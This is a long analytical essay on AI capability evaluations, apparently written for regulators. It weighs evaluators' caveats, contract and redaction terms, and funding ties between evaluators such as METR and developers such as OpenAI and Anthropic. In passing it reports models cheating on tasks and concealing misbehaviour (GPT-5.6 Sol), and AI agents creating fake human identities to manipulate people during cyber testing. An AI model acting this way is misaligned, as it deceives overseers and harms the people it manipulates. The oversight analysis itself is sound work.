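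The best evidence that a developer's testing fell short is a higher score that someone else got from the same model on the same tasks. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. On part of that set, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, which was 0.30 above Anthropic's score and ten times the improvement Anthropic reported between the two models.

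Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. An expert would have to compare the two set-ups before attributing the whole difference to elicitation, but the difference is large enough that Anthropic should be the one to explain it.

Other examples involve different faults. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's poor methods had not caused it to miss a danger. The post calls its examples "cherry-picked", and they do not show how often developers under-elicit their models.

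#### What developers disclose about their elicitation

Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons, because developers publish too little about their own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemistry and biology tests. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied at least partly, but the reporting on any single test generally met far fewer. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation.

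Developers may omit elicitation details for reasons other than poor testing. Reed and colleagues suggest that the details could help attackers or have commercial value. They recommend that a developer give the full details to an independent third party, which could then confirm publicly that the elicitation followed best practice. Without that confirmation, if a developer answers a caveat by citing its own superior testing, outsiders cannot check the evidence.

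The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, and all three researchers helped to write STREAM. They did send their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finalising them.

They also describe a case in which OpenAI's test may have hidden an improvement. On a virology test that asked for one correct answer, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both on a harder version, which required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. However, better prompts might not have revealed the difference, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

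#### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to just days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the allegation to eight people familiar with the matter and says it covered OpenAI's staff as well as outside groups. If the allegation was correct, the same deadline limited both *M*ₒ and *M*d.

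City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The six-month figure is uncertain. miclchen reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but the public record does not show how long each of them had access. At least one evaluator also had more than a week, as METR spent at least 15 days on o3 and o4-mini that spring.

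When a journalist asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and managing severe risks. Neither that policy nor anonymous accounts of testing across the company can establish how many days OpenAI's staff spent on a particular model. A team that has automated its tests may also do the same work in less time. The story gives an enforcer good reason to request the internal test dates for o3, which OpenAI released five days after the story appeared, but it does not prove that those tests under-elicited the model.

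### What OpenAI told METR about its internal results

For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI directly about its own evidence. The system card summarises the answers, which METR calls assurances. OpenAI said that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- the capabilities METR measured were consistent with trends from increases in training computation;
- it knew of no evidence that would "directly contradict METR's core results";
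- there were "no elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance".

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That is fair, because OpenAI's staff knew the model better than anyone. If they didn't know of a much better technique, *R* was probably not drastically higher than METR's result.

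If somebody later showed that GPT-5 could have done far more on METR's kind of task, the same answers would also make it hard for OpenAI to reply that its own staff had already known this. Either OpenAI had evidence that it denied having, which would support a disclosure charge under a law that covers such statements, or its own testing had missed the capability too, which would be a step towards an elicitation charge.

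"Known" covers only what OpenAI's staff had tried or heard about, so a company that had tried very little could truthfully give the same assurance. "Drastically" would allow for a gain of a third, which could take a model from just below a threshold to above it. The assurances supported METR's autonomy tests, so they do not contradict OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the card that the model's hacking scores could improve substantially.

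Three months later, OpenAI gave METR a different assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. It said it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance. This could be true even if such techniques existed, as long as METR had them. METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true for its assessment.

METR could check some of the possible limits itself. It allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. In preliminary tests, the model's estimated time horizon was below an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own. The task sets differed, but here too OpenAI's scaffold gave no advantage.

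### Warnings before the release

A warning before the release shows what the developer knew. OpenAI received METR's interim report on GPT-5 six days before the launch. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the public report omits some context about the interim report, along with details and specific language from the assurance checklist. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. To prove what OpenAI knew before the launch, an enforcer would need the interim report itself.

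The dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how a developer can learn about a problem while testing is under way. METR published this sequence for November 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 7 November | METR receives another checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions on METR's checklist |
| 11 November | METR learns that the 7 November checkpoint counts as final |
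| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 November | METR shares a preliminary report with OpenAI |

The results in METR's report come from after the notice about the bug, except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint. METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, but it had only two days between that notice and its preliminary report. OpenAI presumably knew about the bug, which could also have affected its own tests of that checkpoint. It would be useful to ask OpenAI whether it reran those tests.

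METR noted that if it had found significant risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have been before it received access. The risks it studied could arise while OpenAI used the model internally, or if someone stole the weights. A developer could therefore receive METR's warning in time to delay a public release, but after months of exposure to those risks.

### Later measurements by the same evaluator

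METR dates its update on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI released o1, and lists it as a partnership with the developers. METR had promised more detail on its o1 work, including general autonomy tests and results on RE-Bench. It had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, not the released model, so the update may not be a simple before-and-after comparison.

The update is therefore limited as evidence against OpenAI. A higher result would support under-elicitation only if METR used the same checkpoint, comparable tasks, and techniques that were available when the model was released. Even then, it would show that METR's first test missed something, and the enforcer would still need OpenAI's internal results. The same applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the RE-Bench scores show that METR got more from that model than Anthropic did.

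Later figures can also rise because the evaluator changed the test. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. According to OpenAI, METR had added tasks and switched to different testing software. The second test may not have elicited the model's capabilities any better than the first.

### The developer's defences

#### Every report carries caveats

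Some caveats could appear in any report. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI warned that tests of an updated version "may yield different findings", which is true of almost every model. But *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the level and type of access, so a developer cannot dismiss a detailed account of missing access as standard wording.

Likelihood ratios show how much that difference matters. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates from real reports. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before anyone reads the caveat, that the outside test missed a material amount of capability. Evaluators add a routine caveat to 90% of tests that missed that much and 75% of tests that did not. They add a specific caveat, such as "we used only simple scaffolds and expect higher performance", to 50% of tests that missed that much and 10% of tests that did not.

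The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability:

| Caveat | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 | 0.51 | About 34% |
| Specific | 0.50/0.10 = 5 | 2.14 | About 68% |

The defence works well against the routine caveat, which raises the probability by only four percentage points, but it is much weaker against the specific caveat.

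But 68% is the probability that the *outside* test missed the capability. For an elicitation charge, the developer's tests must have missed it too. The joint probability is

P(both missed it) = P(outside test missed it) × P(developer missed it | outside test missed it).

If the last term is 40%, the joint probability with the specific caveat is only about 27%. If evidence of shared limits raises that term to 80%, the joint probability is about 55%. With the routine caveat and the same strong evidence about the developer, it is 27% again. In this example, the charge is more likely than not only when the enforcer has both a specific caveat and good evidence about the developer's own tests.

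#### Internal testing was longer

This defence can succeed completely. If the developer produces a valid pre-release result close to *R*, the evaluator's short window did not leave the developer with a misleading estimate.

The number of weeks a developer spent testing is a poor substitute for its test results. It may have spent most of that time on early checkpoints, or tested one skill for months and another for an afternoon. Anthropic could work with its own model for as long as it chose, yet the RE-Bench score it reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than half of METR's. The developer should have to show which version it tested, for which capability, with what set-up, and what it found.

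#### Outside tests were only supplementary

OpenAI writes that independent evaluations "supplement" those it conducts under its Preparedness Framework. If a developer reached its conclusion on its own evidence, an evaluator's caveat does little to undermine that conclusion. The developer then has to defend its own tests without relying on the outside ones, even those it cited publicly as reassurance. OpenAI's position is not entirely consistent, because it also says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions.

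Some techniques may be feasible only for the developer. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning of gpt-oss rather than repeat it, because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside major AI labs. So when an evaluator reports that it could not fine-tune a model, the developer cannot leave that work to the evaluator.

#### The model was far below the threshold

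Most caveats about an evaluation become irrelevant when the model's measured capability is far enough below the dangerous level, as it was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes. After projecting OpenAI's progress six months ahead, METR concluded that even a 20-hour horizon would probably be too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. To reach 20 hours, better elicitation would have had to multiply the measured horizon by about 7.4, or the top of METR's confidence interval by 3.4.

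When METR counted successful cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, its estimate nearly doubled to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below 20 hours. The 20-hour figure is METR's, not a threshold in OpenAI's policy, but the defence looks strong for the risks METR assessed.

Even a modest amount of missed biological capability could have changed OpenAI's decision about o3. The margin was small because, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. By contrast, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. A test that understated that model's biological ability would have affected that decision only if the model had in fact reached a still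 higher threshold.

Readers often cannot calculate the margin. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. A developer that claims a wide margin should be able to produce the threshold it used at the time.

Developers sometimes argue instead that the new model adds nothing to what is already available. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released. Such comparisons can still hold when an error affects both models equally. For example, when METR removed the faulty tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. But if Anthropic had underestimated Fable 5, it could have made the same mistake with Opus 5. A model that is no better overall may also be better at a skill the evaluator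 had too little time to test.

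## Checking what the evaluator's contract allowed it to publish

A developer that can edit or block an evaluator's report can remove a caveat before anyone outside sees it. An enforcer therefore needs to know what the developer could change before drawing conclusions from the report's wording, especially from a missing caveat. The contracts are rarely public, but METR puts a short note about its terms at the top of many of its 2026 reports.

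### The terms to look for

"Review" can mean anything from a courtesy copy to a veto, so the label matters less than what the developer could actually do. These are the main terms and their effects:

- A confidentiality agreement bars the evaluator from publishing what it learned in private. That can include the dates of the test and which checkpoint it used, so a report may lack a testing window because the contract kept it secret.
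- A right to review lets the developer read the draft and comment, while the evaluator decides what to change. This takes little weight away from the report, and it helps an enforcer prove that the developer had read the caveat.
- A right to edit lets the developer change the wording itself. Without the drafts, nobody outside can tell who wrote a particular sentence.
- A right to redact lets the developer take out particular information. The evaluator's conclusion may stay in the report after the evidence for it has gone.
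- A veto, or a requirement that the developer approve the text, lets the developer stop publication. It can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator knows about it while drafting.
- A right to disclose redactions lets the evaluator tell readers that the developer removed something and whether it mattered. If the evaluator has this right and reports no redactions, a missing caveat means more.

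Evaluators also have their own secrecy rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know an unreleased model's capabilities, its testing timetable or which developer made it, and they use codenames when they discuss it. Another METR employee who says they know of no problem with a test may never have heard of the test.

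### Four METR documents from 2026

METR worked under different terms in each of these four cases:

| Document | What the developer could do | What METR reported about the review |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Withhold approval; legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final text |
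| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report (October) | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions and no changed conclusions; minor changes only |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic (November) | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. But OpenAI kept the legal right to block some of those conclusions, so METR warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

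The published text gives some support to METR's account. METR wrote, based partly on incidents OpenAI had described to it, that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI approved the post with that passage in it, although METR had also called it reassuring that OpenAI caught and shared such incidents.

METR also said it had made no other changes that it "considered problematic". It could still have made edits that it thought harmless but a court might not. For example, an evaluator might agree to replace "four days" with "a limited period" to protect a confidential schedule, leaving an enforcer with less useful wording. There is no sign that METR did this for Sol, but an enforcer would need the drafts to rule it out.

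METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public. OpenAI's legal power to block publication therefore probably covered conclusions that depended on its answers to METR's questionnaire, but not those that METR could reach by testing the released model.

#### The misalignment review

Anthropic had the broadest power over the October review, since it could have stopped METR from publishing any of it. The review still opens by stating that it was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have insisted on removing that sentence but did not, so the company would find it hard to argue later that the sentence was wrong.

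Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes in wording, some clarification and an improvement to part of their methodology. An enforcer checking this should ask about the methodology first, because a change in method can make a finding stronger or weaker even if the conclusion stays the same.

#### Opus 5.5

Readers can learn less from the note on Opus 5.5. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the text that went into Anthropic's system card. The sign-off shows that METR accepted the final wording, but readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic edited the draft or whether the draft had a stronger caveat.

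Because Anthropic could edit METR's summary, sentences that limit the findings are more persuasive than sentences that reassure. METR's statements that the evaluation was preliminary and was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold remained in the text. A reassuring sentence may be METR's own view in its own words, or Anthropic may have suggested it and METR found it acceptable.

METR worked under the same terms for its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it published on 9 November. By then Anthropic had announced more independent terms for METR's deeper work, but METR had written its observations in September. An enforcer has to check the terms of each report, because one company can have several arrangements with the same evaluator at once.

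### The November assessment

In the November assessment, METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence than it sees in a predeployment test, but could publish only part of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. They interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

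METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how well anyone had elicited a particular model. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

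Readers can examine one important part of the argument. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

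METR had other evidence that it found more informative, and Anthropic redacted most of it. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

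In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the public evidence it was allowed to present. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That is a fair reading, but outsiders cannot confirm it. METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so some experts might remain unconvinced after reading the full file.

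A report that discloses its redactions is more useful to an enforcer than one that doesn't. A lawyer can learn from METR's table that the redacted evidence exists, what it is generally about and that Anthropic has it, which is most of what the lawyer needs to write a request for it. Until someone obtains that evidence, METR's conclusion is expert opinion that the other side's expert cannot fully test.

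Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was released the same day under the same redaction terms. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A company trying to control METR's opinions would have had good reason to object to that sentence.

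METR had gone further in May. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not contain enough evidence to establish that the risk from automated research was very low, although other evidence led METR to agree that it was. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR published its original review, an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and an appendix on the differences, and it recommended the original. Publishing both reviews is more useful than promising that nothing important changed, because readers can compare them.

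### Anthropic's October terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

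*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six-member team can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These press accounts are compatible if Anthropic gave up control of METR's conclusions but kept control of confidential details. What METR can publish would then depend heavily on how the contract defines "sensitive".

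A redaction right aimed at trade secrets would affect some caveats much more than others. Anthropic would have little reason to remove "we had five days", because competitors learn nothing useful from it. If an evaluator wrote that Anthropic's staff had doubled a model's score with a particular training method that the evaluator never got to use, that would be some of the best possible evidence of under-elicitation. It would also describe a method that could help other developers, which is what Anthropic said it was removing in November.

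Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, may not have the same terms as METR. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it wrote that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see, "or how they should report what they find".

### METR's own publication policy

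METR published its approach to transparency in October 2026. In the November assessment, METR wrote that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. METR puts this information in a "redaction summary" at the top of the report.

A developer may have removed details even if the evaluator's summary mentions no redactions. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this "a subjective judgment call". The companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention those removals individually. A detail that matters little to the risk of AI agents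 escaping control might matter a lot to a case about testing time.

The four companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits and additions in response to their comments. But each company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the release of its own information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four METR named joined and then left.

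METR also wrote that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. This is a reasonable editorial rule, but it means that a caveat can be missing from a report even when the developer had no power to remove it. An enforcer who wants to know why a caveat is missing should question the evaluator's staff as well as read the contract.

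Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She says this would let outside scientists form their own views and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

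Her argument applies to caveats too. If an evaluator publishes the number of attempts, the token budget and the scores, an expert can judge whether the test fell short, even if the evaluator never said so.

### What a caveat proves after the developer's review

A caveat that the developer could have removed but left in is usually better evidence than the same words in a report the developer never saw. The developer's staff knew when access began and ended, and they had every reason to correct a mistake that made the company look careless. If the developer later argues that the evaluator had plenty of time, it will have to explain why it did not object to the draft. The lack of an objection is most persuasive for simple facts such as dates. It is less persuasive for an evaluator's prediction that more effort would raise the scores, which the developer may have considered wrong but not worth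 disputing.

The weight a caveat gains by surviving to publication depends on which caveats the developer tends to remove. The invented figures used earlier for specific caveats can illustrate this. The starting chance that the outside test missed a material amount of capability was 30%, and evaluators drafted a caveat for 50% of the tests that missed that much and 10% of those that did not. A caveat is sound here if the test missed that much capability, and mistaken otherwise.

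| What the developer removes | Probability of missed capability, given a published caveat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 68% |
| Half of all caveats, sound or mistaken | About 68% |
| Half of the mistaken caveats and a tenth of the sound ones | About 79% |
| Half of the sound caveats and a tenth of the mistaken ones | About 54% |

If a developer deletes caveats at random, the ones that remain are no more reliable than caveats nobody reviewed. They are more reliable if the developer mostly corrects errors, and less reliable if it mostly deletes caveats that are true and embarrassing. Readers can partly infer which is happening from what is published. Anthropic let METR publish that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, which suggests that Anthropic was not deleting everything that could embarrass it.

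The same figures show why a missing caveat proves so little when the developer had a veto. Suppose the developer removes a share *d* of the caveats that the evaluator drafts, whether they are sound or mistaken. The likelihood ratio for a report without a caveat is then

[1 − 0.5 × (1 − *d*)] / [1 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*)].

A report without a caveat lowers the probability of missed capability from 30% to about 19% if the developer removes no caveats, to about 25% if it removes half of them, and to about 29% if it removes 90%. In the last case, the reader learns almost nothing from the missing caveat.

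A reader who knows only that a veto existed does not know *d*. METR stated that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions on Sol, which is evidence that *d* was low for that report. But a statement about edits does not cover caveats that the evaluator never drafted because it expected the developer to object. Those omissions affect the calculation in the same way as deletions, but they do not appear in the drafts.

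### Whether enforcement would cost evaluators their access

If regulators start using caveats about limited time and access against developers, developers may negotiate the caveats away. A company could ask for a veto over publication in its next contract, choose an evaluator that words its reports more gently, or invite no evaluator at all. The public would then know less about the testing. The most open companies would also suffer most, because a developer that gave METR ten days and let it publish that fact would be accused of under-elicitation, while a developer that allowed no outside testing would avoid the accusation.

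This is worth taking seriously because most outside testing is voluntary, and METR has already offered companies a silent exit and left out some unflattering claims to maintain its relationships, even though no regulator had used its work in a case. Some readers also accept limits on publication in exchange for access. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions in the November assessment, but was willing to tolerate them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report.

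It is hard to say how large the effect would be, because no enforcement case has yet relied on a caveat. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access within months of METR's critical review in May, so criticism alone does not always make a company withdraw. But that review led to no fine or lawsuit, and a company might respond very differently to a report that its lawyers had to defend in court.

#### Choosing charges that reward candour

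An enforcer can reduce the harm by choosing which charge to bring. In an access case, the caveat describes the violation, so the developer would have been better off if the evaluator had never written it. In a disclosure case, the violation is the difference between what the evaluator found and what the developer told the public. The developer can avoid that charge by printing the caveat accurately in its system card. Suppressing the caveat could also work, but that is riskier if the evaluator keeps its drafts.

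Regulators could also reward openness. The European Commission, for example, could treat generous access and unrestricted publication as reasons for a lower fine, which would discourage developers from demanding a veto over publication.

#### Mandatory access

Developers can refuse access only where outside testing is voluntary. A signatory of the EU's Code that stopped inviting outside evaluators would usually avoid a possible charge of allowing too little time for testing, but would face a clearer charge of having no outside evaluator, and the Commission could still appoint its own experts. In the United States, the two federal proposals for compulsory assessments would remove most of a developer's freedom to refuse.

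A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would not by itself protect the evaluators' caveats, because it could still let a company decide what they publish or choose the least demanding evaluator that qualifies. Such a law could also make cooperation worse. Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from interviews and from internal data that staff had to find and explain, and a company that cooperates only because it must can make both much less useful. Mandatory access works best when evaluators also have the right to publish their conclusions and the limits of their tests.

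#### Required disclosure of limits

A narrower reform would require every report on an outside evaluation to state the same basic facts: the dates of access, the checkpoint, the kind of access, what the developer could edit or block, and whether it did so. A law could also make any contract term that prevents this disclosure unenforceable. Developers could then no longer bargain over whether to disclose those facts, and evaluators would not seem hostile for including them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish only the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement.

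The requirement should cover facts, such as dates and access levels, more than opinions. These facts differ from one test to the next, so they stay useful however many reports include them. If a law made every evaluator warn that further testing might reveal more capability, the warning would appear on good and bad tests alike and wouldn't help readers tell them apart.

Even with required disclosure, the public might not see the evidence. A company could truthfully report that it had redacted most of what its evaluator found informative, as METR reported about Anthropic. An evaluator could give the full version to a regulator in confidence, which would protect trade secrets and let an outsider check the conclusion. Cotra's objection would still apply in part, because other scientists could not check the regulator's judgement either.

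Until laws of this kind exist, a careless case is riskier for an enforcer in California than for one in Brussels, because developers in California can respond by no longer inviting evaluators. The California enforcer would do better to start with a developer that contradicted its evaluator's caveat than with one that published the caveat in full.

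## Weighing money and other ties between evaluator and developer

Even an evaluator that controls every word of its report can have reasons to write a weaker or stronger caveat than its results support. Those reasons usually come from its ties to the developer: who pays it, what else it receives, and whether it needs the developer to invite it back.

Ties to the developer matter more when an evaluator predicts whether more effort would have raised a score, or decides whether to mention that its scaffold was simple, than when it reports the start and end dates of its access, which leave little room for distortion.

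### The ties to look for

- **Fees.** If the developer pays, the main questions are whether any of the money depends on the result and how much of the evaluator's income comes from that one customer.
- **Free computing credits.** Evaluators use tokens every time they run a model, and tokens are what developers sell.
- **Equity.** An evaluator that owns shares in the developer, or whose staff do, loses money if a caveat hurts the company.
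- **Other business.** The evaluator may use or resell the developer's products, or advise the developer's customers. It may also have business with a competitor, which could make it harsher. Anthropic is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, whose platform distributes rival developers' models.
- **The next invitation.** An unpaid evaluator has this tie too. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or hires one.
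- **Staff and social connections.** People move between evaluators and developers, share offices and have friends on the other side.

### What the evaluators disclose

#### METR

Donors pay for most of METR's work. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a collaboration with METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

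METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for evaluations are hard to call a payment, because nobody can test a model without running it. They are also cheap, since 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000 at the UK institute's average of about $10 an attempt. Tokens for METR's own research are closer to a grant, so an enforcer should ask how many METR received for each purpose.

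The November assessment of Anthropic falls between the two. Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used Anthropic's free tokens to analyse data, so Anthropic covered a cost that METR would otherwise have paid. Anthropic also supplied METR's embedded team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes.

METR also has government ties. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to provide the European AI Office with technical help in assessing loss of control. In a case brought by the AI Office, the developer's lawyers would point out that METR works for the enforcer. The contract would not make METR's dates wrong, but the Commission would be wise to support METR's opinions with evidence from someone else.

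#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks the companies it works for to pay market value. It does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

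These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but a fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes for a second contract. The published recusal rule covers only financial interests, so a lawyer would need Apollo's full internal policy to know how it treats a tester whose close friend works for the developer.

#### Accenture

Accenture's business with Anthropic goes beyond a testing contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic says that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and that this experience is useful for evaluation. It is useful, because Accenture's staff know how companies use these models. But a consulting firm that builds its clients' systems on Claude also has something to lose if its own evaluators report that Claude is dangerous.

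Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Stanciuc reports that the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. Anthropic would still have a conflict of interest after admitting it, but the admission would make it hard for the company to argue later that its payments were irrelevant.

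A month after announcing the partnership, Anthropic published criteria for independent evaluators. Under these criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture is operationally independent depends on how much of its ordinary work now runs on Claude. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluations, so it would be useful to know whether Faculty's staff help sell or support Claude deployments.

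#### SecureBio, Irregular and the government institutes

For both SecureBio and Irregular, an enforcer needs the contract for the test and the share of the evaluator's income that came from the developer. SecureBio is a non-profit and Irregular is a private company, but neither status shows who paid for a particular test. Anthropic names SecureBio as an evaluator in the same announcement as its independence criteria, but that does not prove SecureBio meets them.

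The government institutes have the weakest financial ties. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes the UK institute as government-funded, so it can pay its staff without a developer's fee, but it needs developers to keep offering access before release. Governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries, and CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business.

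The UK institute has a reputation to protect too. Moody describes an incident during the institute's cyber testing in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. After such an incident, an evaluator might add to its reports warnings that have little to do with the model being tested.

### When the funding itself stays secret

Readers can weigh a tie only if it is disclosed. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, released the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not disclose until 20 December that OpenAI had funded the work. That same day, OpenAI announced o3, with a record score on FrontierMath. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI later explained that its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. It accepted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose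 the partnership to the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

Critics of the arrangement worried that o3's score was too high, whereas under-elicitation would make it too low. But the same kind of contract could hide a payment to an evaluator whose report understates a model's abilities, and a reader who found no mention of funding would wrongly conclude there was none.

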